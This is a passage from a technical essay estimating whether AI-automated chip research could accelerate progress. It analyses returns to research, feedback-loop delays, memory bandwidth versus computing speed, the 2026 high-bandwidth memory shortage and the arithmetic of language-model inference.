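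Guzey and colleagues also object to the count of researchers. Starting from the 8-fold estimate, they suppose that half of semiconductor research now goes into other products, such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a 4-fold rise. If talented engineers also left for software, and the average chip researcher became a quarter as productive, the rise disappears. They offer this as a hypothetical and think it implausible that effort really stayed constant. But if the 18-fold figure is too high, the case for an accelerating loop gets stronger. A 4-fold rise implies an *r* of about 11, and no rise would restore Yudkowsky's original assumption.

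Undercounting research matters more. Chipmakers also benefited from research in other fields, such as materials science, that the count omits. Bloom and colleagues point out that this help makes chip research look more productive than it was, so it cannot explain the decline they found. But it also means that AI systems working only on chips might achieve less than the historical figure suggests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips power better chip-design tools, and the record used to estimate φ also includes this older loop.

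Computing speed per dollar is also a somewhat better basis for *r* than transistor density, because AI researchers need computing. Epoch AI estimates that speed per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which is about 28% a year. If effort is still growing at 6.8%, *r* falls to about 4.

### How much of chip research is thinking?

The effort figures include machines and materials as well as thinking. An *r* of 5 therefore describes what happens when all three double together, whereas AI would directly increase only the thinking.

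Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to correct for this in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They also start from an *r* of about 5, measured in speed per dollar. They reduce it to about 3 by assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, then double it to 6 because better chips let developers train more capable AI models as well as run more copies of existing ones. They lower it to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and then by a further, unspecified amount because some experts think present chip technology is near its limits. They conclude that *r* is "comfortably above 1" and put the chance that this loop accelerates at about 65%, setting aside human obstacles such as regulation.

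The step from 3 to 6 is the most open to doubt, since it depends on how much a larger training run improves a model's research. Without that step, the same proportional reduction for harder problems would leave *r* at about 2. Multiplying 5 by the 60% figure also assumes that extra thinking can make up for a fixed stock of equipment indefinitely, with each doubling of thought giving three fifths of the benefit of doubling everything. If engineers eventually have nothing useful left to do until a machine is free, more thinking adds nothing, whatever its share of past spending.

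Rapid growth in research effort creates a separate problem. Chip companies took 43 years to raise their effort 18-fold, which gave them time to train people and divide up the work. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that λ could be lower if the industry tried to double its research in a single year, because researchers would duplicate more of each other's work. A population of AI researchers might double much faster than that. With φ still at 0.8, a λ of 0.5 would give an *r* of 2.5, and acceleration would fail only if λ fell below 0.2. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional method infers the strength of the loop from historical growth rates. That inference is safe only if many AI researchers working at once combine their efforts about as well as a slowly growing human profession did.

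### Wafers, factories and waiting

In the equation, researchers start using each improvement immediately, but engineers first have to simulate the new chip design on existing computers, send it to a factory, test the result and fix what went wrong.

Research on manufacturing depends even more on physical trials. To find out whether a new way of forming transistors works, engineers must process silicon wafers (the thin discs on which factories build chips) and measure the results. Abundant AI thinking would speed up this research less than it would speed up simulation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about slow or expensive experiments in general.

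If one step in the feedback loop never gets faster, growth can't become infinite by any given date, however large the improvements are. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of trips fit before any given date, and each adds a finite improvement.

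Growth can still be very fast with a minimum delay. Suppose *r* is 5 and the number of chips is fixed, but the AI researchers can move onto better chips only at set intervals. The table shows chip technology relative to its starting level.

| Years elapsed | Human researchers, at a two-year doubling | New chips at once | New chips every year | New chips every three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8× | 9.3× | 3.9× | 2.6× |
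| 6 | 8× | infinite after 3.6 years | 13,000× | 16× |
| 9 | 23× | – | beyond any physical limit | 3,400× |

With a three-year wait, AI researchers do slightly worse than the historical trend at first, because human research effort would have grown by a fifth in that time. They are ahead of the trend by the sixth year and far ahead by the ninth. An observer in the early years might see nothing unusual in the chip market. The calculation keeps *r* at 5, although *r* would almost certainly fall as chips approached physical limits.

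In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that better chip technology could multiply the computing available to AI by about a million before it reaches physical limits. If computing doubled every two years, that would take about 40 years. Faster growth could reach the limits within a decade, and the feedback loop between AI and chip research would then stop.

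### Three loops with different delays

The same paper distinguishes three ways AI could improve AI. AI systems could write better software, design better chips or, with robots, build more chips. The estimates below combine figures from both 2025 papers by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill. The chances again leave out obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | Main delay | Returns to research | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room for improvement |
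|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | around 1, perhaps slightly higher | about 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to equip factories and make enough chips | comfortably above 1 | about 65% | million-fold |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | well above 1 | about 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

The loops with the longest delays are the most likely to accelerate. Robots that build chip factories could also build more robots, so doubling the number of robots should at least double output until raw materials run short, but each new factory takes years. Software is quick to change, but its returns to research are close to the threshold for acceleration. Moore's law belongs to the middle row, where better chip technology makes each chip faster and provides more computing speed per dollar. The last row covers the total capacity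 of all installed chips, which can grow even if no chip gets faster.

The delay before better chip technology takes effect depends on what has to change. Davidson and colleagues say that factories can start making a new design within weeks, but that replacing the existing stock takes much longer. They estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year, because Nvidia's sales of AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months. A developer could benefit sooner by giving the first new chips to its AI researchers.

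These figures apply best to new designs for existing factories. Moore's law has also depended on finer manufacturing, which can require new machines or whole new factories. For those improvements, "many months" is probably too short, and the delay could be closer to the years estimated for chip production. An AI that exhausted the possible designs for today's factories would face that longer delay.

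The loops also reinforce one another, and in the simplest models their values of *r* add up. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. On that estimate, chip research would not need to be fully automated. Ord's point applies to such models too, since a minimum delay would make growth very fast but finite.

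### What AI has done for chip design so far

AI already does some of this work. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip arranges blocks of circuitry on a chip, and Google has used it on several generations of its TPUs, although outside researchers have disputed how far it improves on commercial software. In 2025, Google DeepMind's coding system AlphaEvolve proposed a simplification to an arithmetic circuit that Google planned to include in a later TPU. These systems are useful for individual steps, but they don't remove the wait for a factory.

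Chip design was still a long way from full automation in 2026. In *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year plan whose many contributors include engineers from Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) describe AI as developing over months and hardware over years. They call for AI at every stage of design, from generating circuit code to checking the finished design, and say the industry still has to build this. They aim to make AI training and use a thousand times more efficient within ten years. Efficiency would have to double every year, whereas speed per dollar has recently taken two and a half years to double, but they expect better AI algorithms to supply part of the gain.

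Ord's examples of AI helping to build AI, which include more efficient algorithms, code for new systems and automated experiments, are also about software. This evidence does not show that AI has shortened the interval between chip generations. Even a shorter interval would not be conclusive, because a company can also release chips faster by hiring more engineers or running several design teams in parallel. The clearest sign of the loop would be chips improving faster while total spending on chip research, including the cost of running the AI, grew no faster than before.

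## Has bandwidth grown more slowly than computing speed?

Doubling a chip's computing speed helps an AI researcher little if data doesn't reach the chip any faster. The earlier estimate of how long slow memory would delay an intelligence explosion therefore depended on how fast bandwidth grows, and its pessimistic case assumed a doubling every 4.1 years. On a single chip, memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed for decades, but since 2022 it has doubled much more often than every 4.1 years. Across all the AI chips in the world, total bandwidth has recently grown faster than total computing speed.

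### The memory wall

In 1990 the computer scientist John Ousterhout measured how fast operating systems ran on new machines and concluded that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processors. Five years later William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the memory wall.

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain the argument with simple arithmetic in *AI and Memory Wall*. A processor looks for each number first in its cache, and goes to main memory only if the number isn't there. Suppose it finds 80% of its numbers in the cache and does one operation per cycle, or tick of its clock. It has to go to main memory once in every five operations. If that trip takes more than five cycles, the processor finishes its other work and has to wait, and a faster processor would not get the work done any sooner.

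A bigger cache helps for a while. If the processor finds 95% of its numbers there, it goes to memory once in 20 operations, so each trip can take up to 20 cycles before memory limits its speed. But as processors sped up, each trip took more cycles, and two doublings take it from five cycles to 20. Wulf and McKee pointed out that processors and memory were both improving exponentially, with processors improving faster, and that "the difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially."

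In 2004 David Patterson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared several generations of processors, memory, networks and disks, and found that latency improved by only 20 to 40% in the time bandwidth took to double. Engineers can add bandwidth by running more wires side by side, but each signal still has to travel the whole distance.

### Why memory falls behind

Shrinking transistors lets engineers fit more arithmetic units onto a chip, but this does little to improve the wires leading out of the chip. In an AI chip the main memory sits beside the processor, so data has to cross the processor's edge. If engineers fit twice as many transistors into the same area, the edge stays the same length. To carry twice as much data across it, they have to fit more wires into each millimetre of edge or send bits faster down each wire.

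AI chips gain bandwidth both by adding connections to memory and by making each connection faster. The bandwidth of one stack of high-bandwidth memory is the number of its connections multiplied by the speed of each. HBM4, the newest kind, has 2,048 connections per stack. The industry standard sets the speed of each at 8 billion bits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD’s MI450, report claims*, which gives the stack about 2 trillion bytes a second. At 10 billion bits a second per connection, it would deliver 2.56 trillion. Ordinary chip packages cannot hold so many fine wires, so manufacturers mount the processor and the memory side by side on a thin sheet of silicon that carries the wiring, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes. Only a few companies can do this, and a shortage of such packaging was the main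 limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025.

Moving data also takes energy. To send a bit, a chip has to charge a wire, and longer wires need more charge. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, cite "energy-intensive data movement" as a reason for using 4-bit numbers on Google's newest chips, which leave fewer bits to move. If moving each bit takes four trillionths of a joule, a typical figure for high-bandwidth memory, a chip that moves 19.2 trillion bytes a second, as Nvidia's newest does, would use about 600 watts just to move data to and from its memory. An entire H100 uses at most about 700 watts. Unless engineers cut the energy per bit, doubling the bandwidth would double those 600 watts.

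Part of the gap is a design choice, though, because physical limits don't fix the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. Gholami and colleagues note that designers can give up some peak speed for bigger caches and a faster supply of data to the arithmetic units, as the makers of ordinary processors do. Designers of AI chips have mostly aimed for maximum peak speed, but they can change this if customers start to care more about bandwidth.

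### Two measurements of the gap

Gholami and colleagues measured the gap from 1998, when Yann LeCun presented LeNet-5, an early neural network that read handwritten digits. They used the R10000, the processor used to report how much computation LeNet-5's training took, as their baseline and fitted trend lines to the server and AI hardware that followed. Over 20 years, peak computing speed grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold.

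Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers a shorter period and a narrower set of machines: 47 graphics chips, TPUs and similar accelerators that AI researchers commonly used between 2010 and 2023. Epoch AI took peak speeds and bandwidths from the makers' data sheets and used 32-bit arithmetic speeds throughout, so that a switch to numbers with fewer bits would not look like better hardware.

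Gholami and colleagues report growth per two years and Epoch AI reports doubling times, so the table puts both sets of estimates in the same units. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* every two years has a doubling time of 2 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g* years. The 20-year figures for Epoch AI extend its trend beyond the 13 years of its data.

| Quantity | Growth every two years | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years |
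|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (Gholami and colleagues) | 3.0× | 1.3 years | 60,000× |
| Memory bandwidth (Gholami and colleagues) | 1.6× | 2.9 years | 100× |
| Interconnect bandwidth (Gholami and colleagues) | 1.4× | 4.1 years | 30× |
| Peak speed at 32 bits (Epoch AI) | 1.8× | 2.3 years | 400× |
| Memory bandwidth (Epoch AI) | 1.4× | 4.1 years | 30× |

Both studies find that computing speed grew faster than memory bandwidth, but they disagree widely about how much. The ratio of speed to bandwidth doubles every 2.2 years on Gholami and colleagues' figures and every 5.2 years on Epoch AI's.

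Gholami and colleagues and Epoch AI disagree mostly about how fast computing speed has grown. The R10000 was a general-purpose processor that did only a few operations at a time, and by the end of Gholami and colleagues' period, AI ran on chips with thousands of arithmetic units. The switch to such chips greatly raised peak speed, but it could happen only once. Epoch AI's data begin in 2010, when graphics chips were already massively parallel, so its trend misses most of that increase.

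Number formats explain much of the rest. Epoch AI found that AI chips do 16-bit arithmetic about 8 times as fast, on average, as 32-bit arithmetic, because they have special circuits for it. That adds three doublings to the between five and six that 32-bit speed went through from 2010 to 2023, which gives a doubling about every 1.5 years. This is close to Gholami and colleagues' 1.3 years and matches Epoch AI's later estimate, which allows for the change of formats. Progress within a single format has been steadier. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds the 2.3-year rate for 16-bit arithmetic as well.

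Comparing operations with bytes leaves out the fact that smaller numbers help memory too. Epoch AI found that chips are about 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones. An 8-bit number takes up a quarter of the space, so the same memory delivers four times as many numbers each second. Arithmetic therefore sped up about three times as much as the delivery of numbers from memory, not 13 times as much.

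The estimates for memory bandwidth are closer together. Epoch AI estimates that it doubles every 3 to 5 years, and Gholami and colleagues' estimate of 2.9 years falls just outside that range. The gap between speed and bandwidth does not come from an odd selection of AI chips, because Epoch AI also found it in 1,948 ordinary graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, most of them never used for AI. Their speed doubled every 2.3 years and their bandwidth every 3.6.

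How fast bandwidth between chips has grown depends heavily on which links one counts. PCI Express, the standard connection inside most computers, went from 32 billion bytes a second in 2011 to 128 billion in 2023, doubling every six years. But the makers of AI chips developed faster links of their own. The H100's NVLink carries 900 billion bytes a second, which is a doubling every two and a half years from the 2011 PCI Express figure.

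### The chips of 2026

Neither study covers the chips that AI companies were buying in 2026. Nvidia's main product that year was the Blackwell family, which it sells in racks of 72 chips. Its successor, Rubin, was reaching full production at the end of the year. Google Cloud was renting out Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. In November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the eighth generation as "coming soon".

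The table compares these chips with the H100 of 2022. The last column gives the number of operations a chip can do, at peak speed, in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. Counting numbers instead of bytes makes the figures for 8-bit and 4-bit chips comparable, because halving the bits per number roughly doubles both the operations a chip can do per second and the numbers it can fetch per second. How much a high ratio slows a program depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it fetches.

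| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | Operations per number delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,980 at 8 bits | 3.35 | 590 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, GB200 rack | 10,000 at 4 bits | 8 | 625 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, GB300 rack | 15,000 at 4 bits | 8 | 940 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35,000 at 4 bits | 19.2 | 910 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,600 at 8 bits | 7.4 | 625 |
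| Google TPU 8t, for training | 12,600 at 4 bits | 6.5 | 965 |
| Google TPU 8i, for running models | 10,100 at 4 bits | 8.6 | 590 |

Rubin's figures come from Nvidia, and those for the newest TPUs come from Gupta and Mugazambi. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists the two Blackwell racks.

Rubin has 5.7 times the memory bandwidth of the H100, a doubling about every 1.6 years, but arithmetic speed grew faster. At 8 bits, Rubin does 17,500 trillion operations a second, almost nine times as many as the H100, so it can do about 1.5 times as many operations for each number delivered from memory. At that rate, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth would take more than six years to double, which is slower than either historical trend.

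Almost all of the increase in the gap over those four years came in a single step, from the GB200 to the GB300, when Nvidia raised 4-bit speed by half and left the bandwidth unchanged. In the step to Rubin, bandwidth rose 2.4-fold and arithmetic speed 2.3-fold.

The answer also depends on the number format. At 16 bits, a Rubin does 4,000 trillion operations a second, about four times the H100's 990 trillion, so for developers who still train at that precision, bandwidth has grown faster than computing speed. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI used for its 2023 trend, Rubin is about twice as fast as the H100. Nvidia has concentrated on 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic because developers increasingly use it, above all to run finished models. Those formats are more relevant to most AI work today.

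Nvidia got the extra bandwidth mainly by adding memory stacks and doubling the connections to each one. An H100 has five active stacks with 1,024 connections each, and a Rubin has eight stacks with 2,048 each. That makes 3.2 times as many connections, and each one runs about 1.8 times as fast. When Nvidia announced Rubin in January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes a second. Reaching that speed required memory makers to run their chips well beyond the industry standard, and SemiAnalysis reported that they were struggling and would probably start at around 20 trillion. Nvidia now lists 19.2 trillion, 13% below the announcement. At the announced speed, Rubin would do about 800 operations per number delivered, a clear improvement on the GB300. At the listed speed, the two are nearly tied.

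Google's TPU 8t, designed for training models, has 11.5% less bandwidth than the older Ironwood, a cut that Tom's Hardware attributes to cost and manufacturing yield. The TPU 8i, designed for running models, has less computing speed than the 8t but more bandwidth. Google told engineers in 2026 that running a model needs more memory per unit of computing than training one does, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*. The TPU 8i does about as many operations per number transferred as the four-year-old H100. Google has also announced a larger version, the TPU 8i Max, with twice the computing speed and twice the bandwidth, so the ratio is unchanged.

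On single chips designed mainly for arithmetic, the gap between computing speed and bandwidth is still widening, though more slowly than before 2022. Buyers can avoid this by choosing a chip with more bandwidth.

### The world's stock of chips

Total capacity depends more on which chips buyers choose than on what the fastest chip can do. Epoch AI estimated the total memory bandwidth of AI chips from the five largest designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei) by multiplying the number of each model shipped each quarter by that model's bandwidth. The main difficulty was that Nvidia reports combined sales of the H100 and its successor, the H200, which has much faster memory. Epoch AI assumed that the H200's share rose along an S-shaped curve and fitted the curve to six public clues, such as a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that the company had sold four million chips of that generation.

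Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that chips shipped since 2022 had a combined memory bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes per second by the end of 2025, and that this total was growing 4.1-fold a year (4.0 to 4.5, given uncertainty about chip variants). In May 2026 it estimated that total computing capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. At these rates, bandwidth was doubling every 5.9 months and computing capacity every 6.8 months, so bandwidth per unit of computing capacity was rising by about a fifth each year.

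Both rates are high partly because AI chip sales were small in 2022, so the running totals started from a low base. More recent figures are lower. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, although the capacity to run AI agents, as measured by Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, had grown 4.6-fold.

Total bandwidth can grow faster than total computing even while the gap between them widens on the leading chips, because the totals depend on which chips people buy. If a company switches from buying H100s to buying the same number of H200s, which have the same arithmetic units and 43% more bandwidth, its computing capacity grows as before and its bandwidth grows faster. Something like this happened across the market. Epoch AI estimates that H200s made up about 5% of that generation's sales in the second quarter of 2024 and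 about 85% by the first quarter of 2025.

But that switch was too small to explain the whole difference. Epoch AI's evidence implies that Nvidia had shipped about 1.3 million H200s by the start of 2026, and their extra bandwidth comes to less than 3% of the world total. Blackwell doesn't explain the difference either, because the 48,000 racks sold by the end of 2025 had about 40% of the world's memory bandwidth and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about 40% of its computing capacity. The rest would have to come from other makers' chips, or from differences in how Epoch AI counted the two totals. It is safer to conclude that total bandwidth has kept up with total computing than that it has pulled far ahead.

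The reversal could also be temporary. The data end in 2025, when GB300 racks, which have 50% more arithmetic per unit of bandwidth than the GB200, were only beginning to replace it. Epoch AI expects total computing to limit the running of AI models in the long run, because computing grows more slowly than bandwidth in its figures. But if buyers move to chips like the GB300 and the TPU 8t, bandwidth could again grow more slowly than computing.

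### What memory costs

Extra bandwidth has become expensive. Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on the parts of their AI chips, excluding the rest of the computer. High-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of that spending in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while the processor silicon, which does the calculating, stayed at 13 to 14%.

Epoch AI's ranges leave the exact size of the rise uncertain. Allowing only for uncertainty about memory prices, memory's share was between 48% and 56% at the start and between 60% and 67% at the end. The ranges would overlap if every part's cost were at an unfavourable extreme. But the growth in total spending, from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, also suggests a rise, since memory made up about $20 billion of the increase.

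The same four companies took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value, according to Epoch AI. They used only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon, which phones and personal computers also need. The memory share is less striking given that hardly anyone buys high-bandwidth memory except for AI, and that US export controls had just shut out Chinese customers, who had been major buyers in 2024. But the difference affects how easily the companies can expand, because an AI chip designer can outbid a phone maker for processor silicon but has to wait for memory makers to produce more high-bandwidth memory.

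### The shortage of late 2026

Three companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In late 2026 none of them could meet demand.

SK Hynix said in October that customers wanted twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it could supply, and that it had sold its output until 2029 (Asianet Newsable, *SKHY Stock Jumps Premarket*). Fourteen customers had signed contracts, typically for five years, that covered more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung had allocated all its HBM4 for 2027 and expected shortages to worsen that year and continue in 2028 (CNews, 2026, *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет*, in Russian, on Samsung's results). Micron's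 chief executive expected supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

These companies profit from high prices and have reason to stress scarcity, but memory prices have in fact risen sharply. The market-research firm Counterpoint found that revenue from DRAM, the broad type of memory that includes the high-bandwidth kind, rose 369% in a year while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Ordinary DRAM had gone from 20 or 30 cents a gigabit (a billion bits) to about $2, and HBM4 was heading for $4. A Rubin chip holds 288 billion bytes, or about 2,300 gigabits, so at $4 a gigabit its memory alone would cost about $9,200, more than Nvidia's flagship chip did in 2016. Rubin's memory is 2.4 times as fast as the same quantity in a GB300, so buyers get more bandwidth per dollar only if the price per gigabit has risen by a factor of less than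 2.4.

Samsung expects supply to stay short partly because the next two generations of high-bandwidth memory, HBM4E and HBM5, need larger pieces of silicon and more layers of wiring, so each unit takes up more of a factory's output. Memory makers have also been converting production lines from ordinary memory, which has made phones and laptops more expensive. A Samsung executive expected high-bandwidth memory to be nearly 30% of all DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

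By a rough estimate from those figures, total bandwidth could keep growing fourfold a year for one more year. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that Counterpoint expects the industry's DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, or about 22% a year. If high-bandwidth memory's share also rises from 20% to 30% in 2027, its output will grow about 1.8-fold that year. If every buyer also switched that year from the memory in the GB300 to the faster memory in Rubin, the bandwidth shipped would grow 1.8 × 2.4, or about 4.4-fold.

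Growth would then slow sharply. Some forecasters expect the share to reach almost 40% by 2029. If capacity kept growing at the same rate, that would raise output by about 1.4-fold a year. Any further growth in bandwidth would have to come from faster memory, and makers bring out a new generation only every few years. The estimate ignores differences in how much silicon each generation needs, and these would probably make the slowdown worse.

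New factories should ease the memory shortage from 2028. Memory makers have often built too much after past shortages, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that they could do so again. Memory would then become cheap just as designers were deciding how much to put on their next chips, and the gap between computing speed and bandwidth could narrow without any advance in physics.

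## When does an AI model wait for data instead of arithmetic?

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory badly slows some AI work and hardly affects other work. Language models do both kinds of work whenever they answer a question.

### Arithmetic intensity

A chip waits for data when a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte moved, is lower than the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it waits for data when a program does fewer than about 295 such operations per byte.

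Engineers estimate how long a step will take with a simple rule:

time = max(operations ÷ computing speed, bytes ÷ bandwidth)

The rule takes the longer of the two times instead of adding them, because a chip can fetch the data for its next calculation while it does the current one. Epoch AI adds that one time is often so much longer than the other that adding them would give nearly the same result.

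A language model stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers, called weights, and it handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the chip multiplies each weight by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so processing a single token has an arithmetic intensity of about 1. With 8-bit weights it is about 2, but the H100 also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so in both formats it could process about 295 tokens in the time it takes to load the weights. If it handles fewer tokens than that at once, it waits for memory. Fergus Finn's *How fast can an LLM go?* gives the same threshold.

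### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model first processes the user's prompt, in a stage called prefill. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip loads the weights once and uses them on every token. A prompt of a thousand tokens is enough to keep an H100 busy with arithmetic. During prefill, the model also stores a set of numbers for each token, which it uses when processing later tokens. Engineers call this store the KV cache, but "attention memory" describes it better, since attention is the step that uses information from earlier tokens.

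In the next stage, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chip must reload all the weights and load the attention memory of the whole text so far.

Gholami and colleagues saw the difference in much smaller models. They compared BERT, which processes a whole text at once, with GPT-2, which writes token by token, on an ordinary Intel processor serving one user at a time. GPT-2 took much longer, although it did a similar amount of arithmetic.

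In a larger example on Finn's page, two H100s run Llama 3 70B, a model with about 70 billion weights, for 64 users. Each user sends a prompt of 1,024 tokens and gets an answer of the same length. Reading one prompt takes about 37 milliseconds (ms), and arithmetic is the limit throughout. To write one token for each of the 64 users, the chips must load 69 billion bytes of weights and 16 billion bytes of attention memory, which takes 12.8 ms. The arithmetic for those 64 tokens takes only a little over 2 ms, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 80% of the time. These figures assume ideal performance, and real systems reached 20 to 50% of it on most chips and settings.

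Arithmetic speed hardly matters when a model serves only one user. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents software for modelling AI hardware, simulates a small Llama model generating text for one user. In the simulation, 10% more memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by 8.8%, while 10% more peak FLOP/s has no effect.

The balance between reading and writing depends on how people use the model. Schreiber, in *Inference Performance from First Principles*, calculates that writing takes most of the time in ordinary chat, where prompts are short and answers long. Reading takes a significant share when a model searches documents or uses software tools, because these add a lot of text to the prompt. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that newer reasoning models write long chains of intermediate thoughts before they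 answer. Ma and Patterson consider memory and the delay between chips, rather than arithmetic, the main hardware problems in writing.

### A trillion weights on 72 chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI worked through both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on one of Nvidia's GB200 racks. The rack's 72 chips can do a total of 720,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and move 576 trillion bytes per second. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token to a few specialised parts of itself, so it uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights on any one token. Each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000, and the rack serves B users at once.

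When the model reads, each token needs 64 billion operations on the weights, which take the rack about 0.09 millionths of a second. NVIDIA (2026) lists 61 layers for the model, each with 64 attention heads that refer back to the text in parallel. By Epoch AI's formula, attention therefore adds 2 × 256 × 8,000 × 64 × 61, or about 16 billion, operations per token. The rack does these in 8-bit arithmetic at half the speed, so they take about 0.04 millionths of a second. Reading 8,000 tokens thus takes about 1 ms of arithmetic per user. Moving the data is much quicker because the rack loads the weights only once for all users together. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 billion bytes and load in 0.9 ms. Storing the attention memory adds only 0.0005 ms per user.

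To generate the answer, the rack has to load those 500 billion bytes for each of the 1,000 tokens, which takes 868 ms in total. It also reloads each user's attention memory for every token, which adds 0.5 ms per user over the whole answer. The arithmetic takes about 0.3 ms per user.

| Stage, for B users | Time spent calculating | Time spent moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens | 1·B ms | 0.9 + 0.0005·B ms |
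| Writing 1,000 tokens | 0.3·B ms | 868 + 0.5·B ms |

Arithmetic therefore limits how fast the model reads, and data movement limits how fast it writes, however many users it serves. Adding users spreads the 868 ms over more people, but each new user also adds a separate attention memory, and moving that memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

A rack can do better by running the stages together, reading new prompts while it writes answers to earlier ones. The total time is then either the total arithmetic time or the total data-movement time, whichever is longer. For B users, Epoch AI puts these at 1.5·B ms and 869 + 0.5·B ms, which are equal at about 870 users. The rack waits for data when it has fewer users than that. Beyond that point arithmetic is the limit, so adding users slows everyone down without raising total output.

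The arithmetic total of 1.5·B ms probably contains a slip. Epoch AI gives the arithmetic for writing as 0.3·B ms "for each decoding step" but uses 0.5·B ms in the sum. Its formulas give about 0.28·B ms for all 1,000 tokens, so 0.3·B ms is the right figure, but for the whole answer rather than each step. The total is then 1.3·B ms, and the limit switches at about 1,090 users instead of 870, which makes little practical difference.

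The gap between ideal and real hardware matters more. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's basic design, and found that the formulas overestimated speed about fivefold on average. They fit the runs best with chips at 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, and with 5 ms added to each step for other delays. The 30% also covers time spent sending data between chips, which the formulas leave out, so it doesn't measure how fast the memory itself runs.

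With these efficiencies, arithmetic takes 2.0·B ms and data movement about 2,900 + 1.7·B ms, so data movement is the limit up to about 8,700 users and arithmetic is the limit beyond that. Epoch AI's 1.5·B would put the switch at about 4,500. The estimates differ this much because the two times grow at nearly the same rate as users are added, so small errors greatly change the number of users at which they are equal.

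Providers rarely run a model in this plain form, though. Epoch AI thinks most use speculative decoding, which cuts the data movement in writing by about two thirds. With the measured efficiencies, that would bring the switch down to about 670 users. Allowing for real efficiencies lowers Epoch AI's final estimate of the rack's output by just over a third, from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. If bandwidth were the limit, the estimate would fall by about 70%. So for prompts of 8,000 tokens, a well-run rack is limited mainly by arithmetic.

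### Long prompts

Epoch AI makes two statements about longer prompts that seem to conflict. It calculates that with 25,000-token prompts, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users instead of 869. But it later describes long requests, such as those in software engineering, as "more deeply memory-bound".

Whether a model waits for data or arithmetic depends on whether it has read the prompt before. When a prompt is new, attention relates every token to the earlier ones, so the arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length. By Epoch AI's formulas, reading a new prompt of 128,000 tokens takes the rack about 100 ms of arithmetic per user. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes only about 3 ms of arithmetic and 7 ms of data movement, not counting the shared weights, so arithmetic is the limit.

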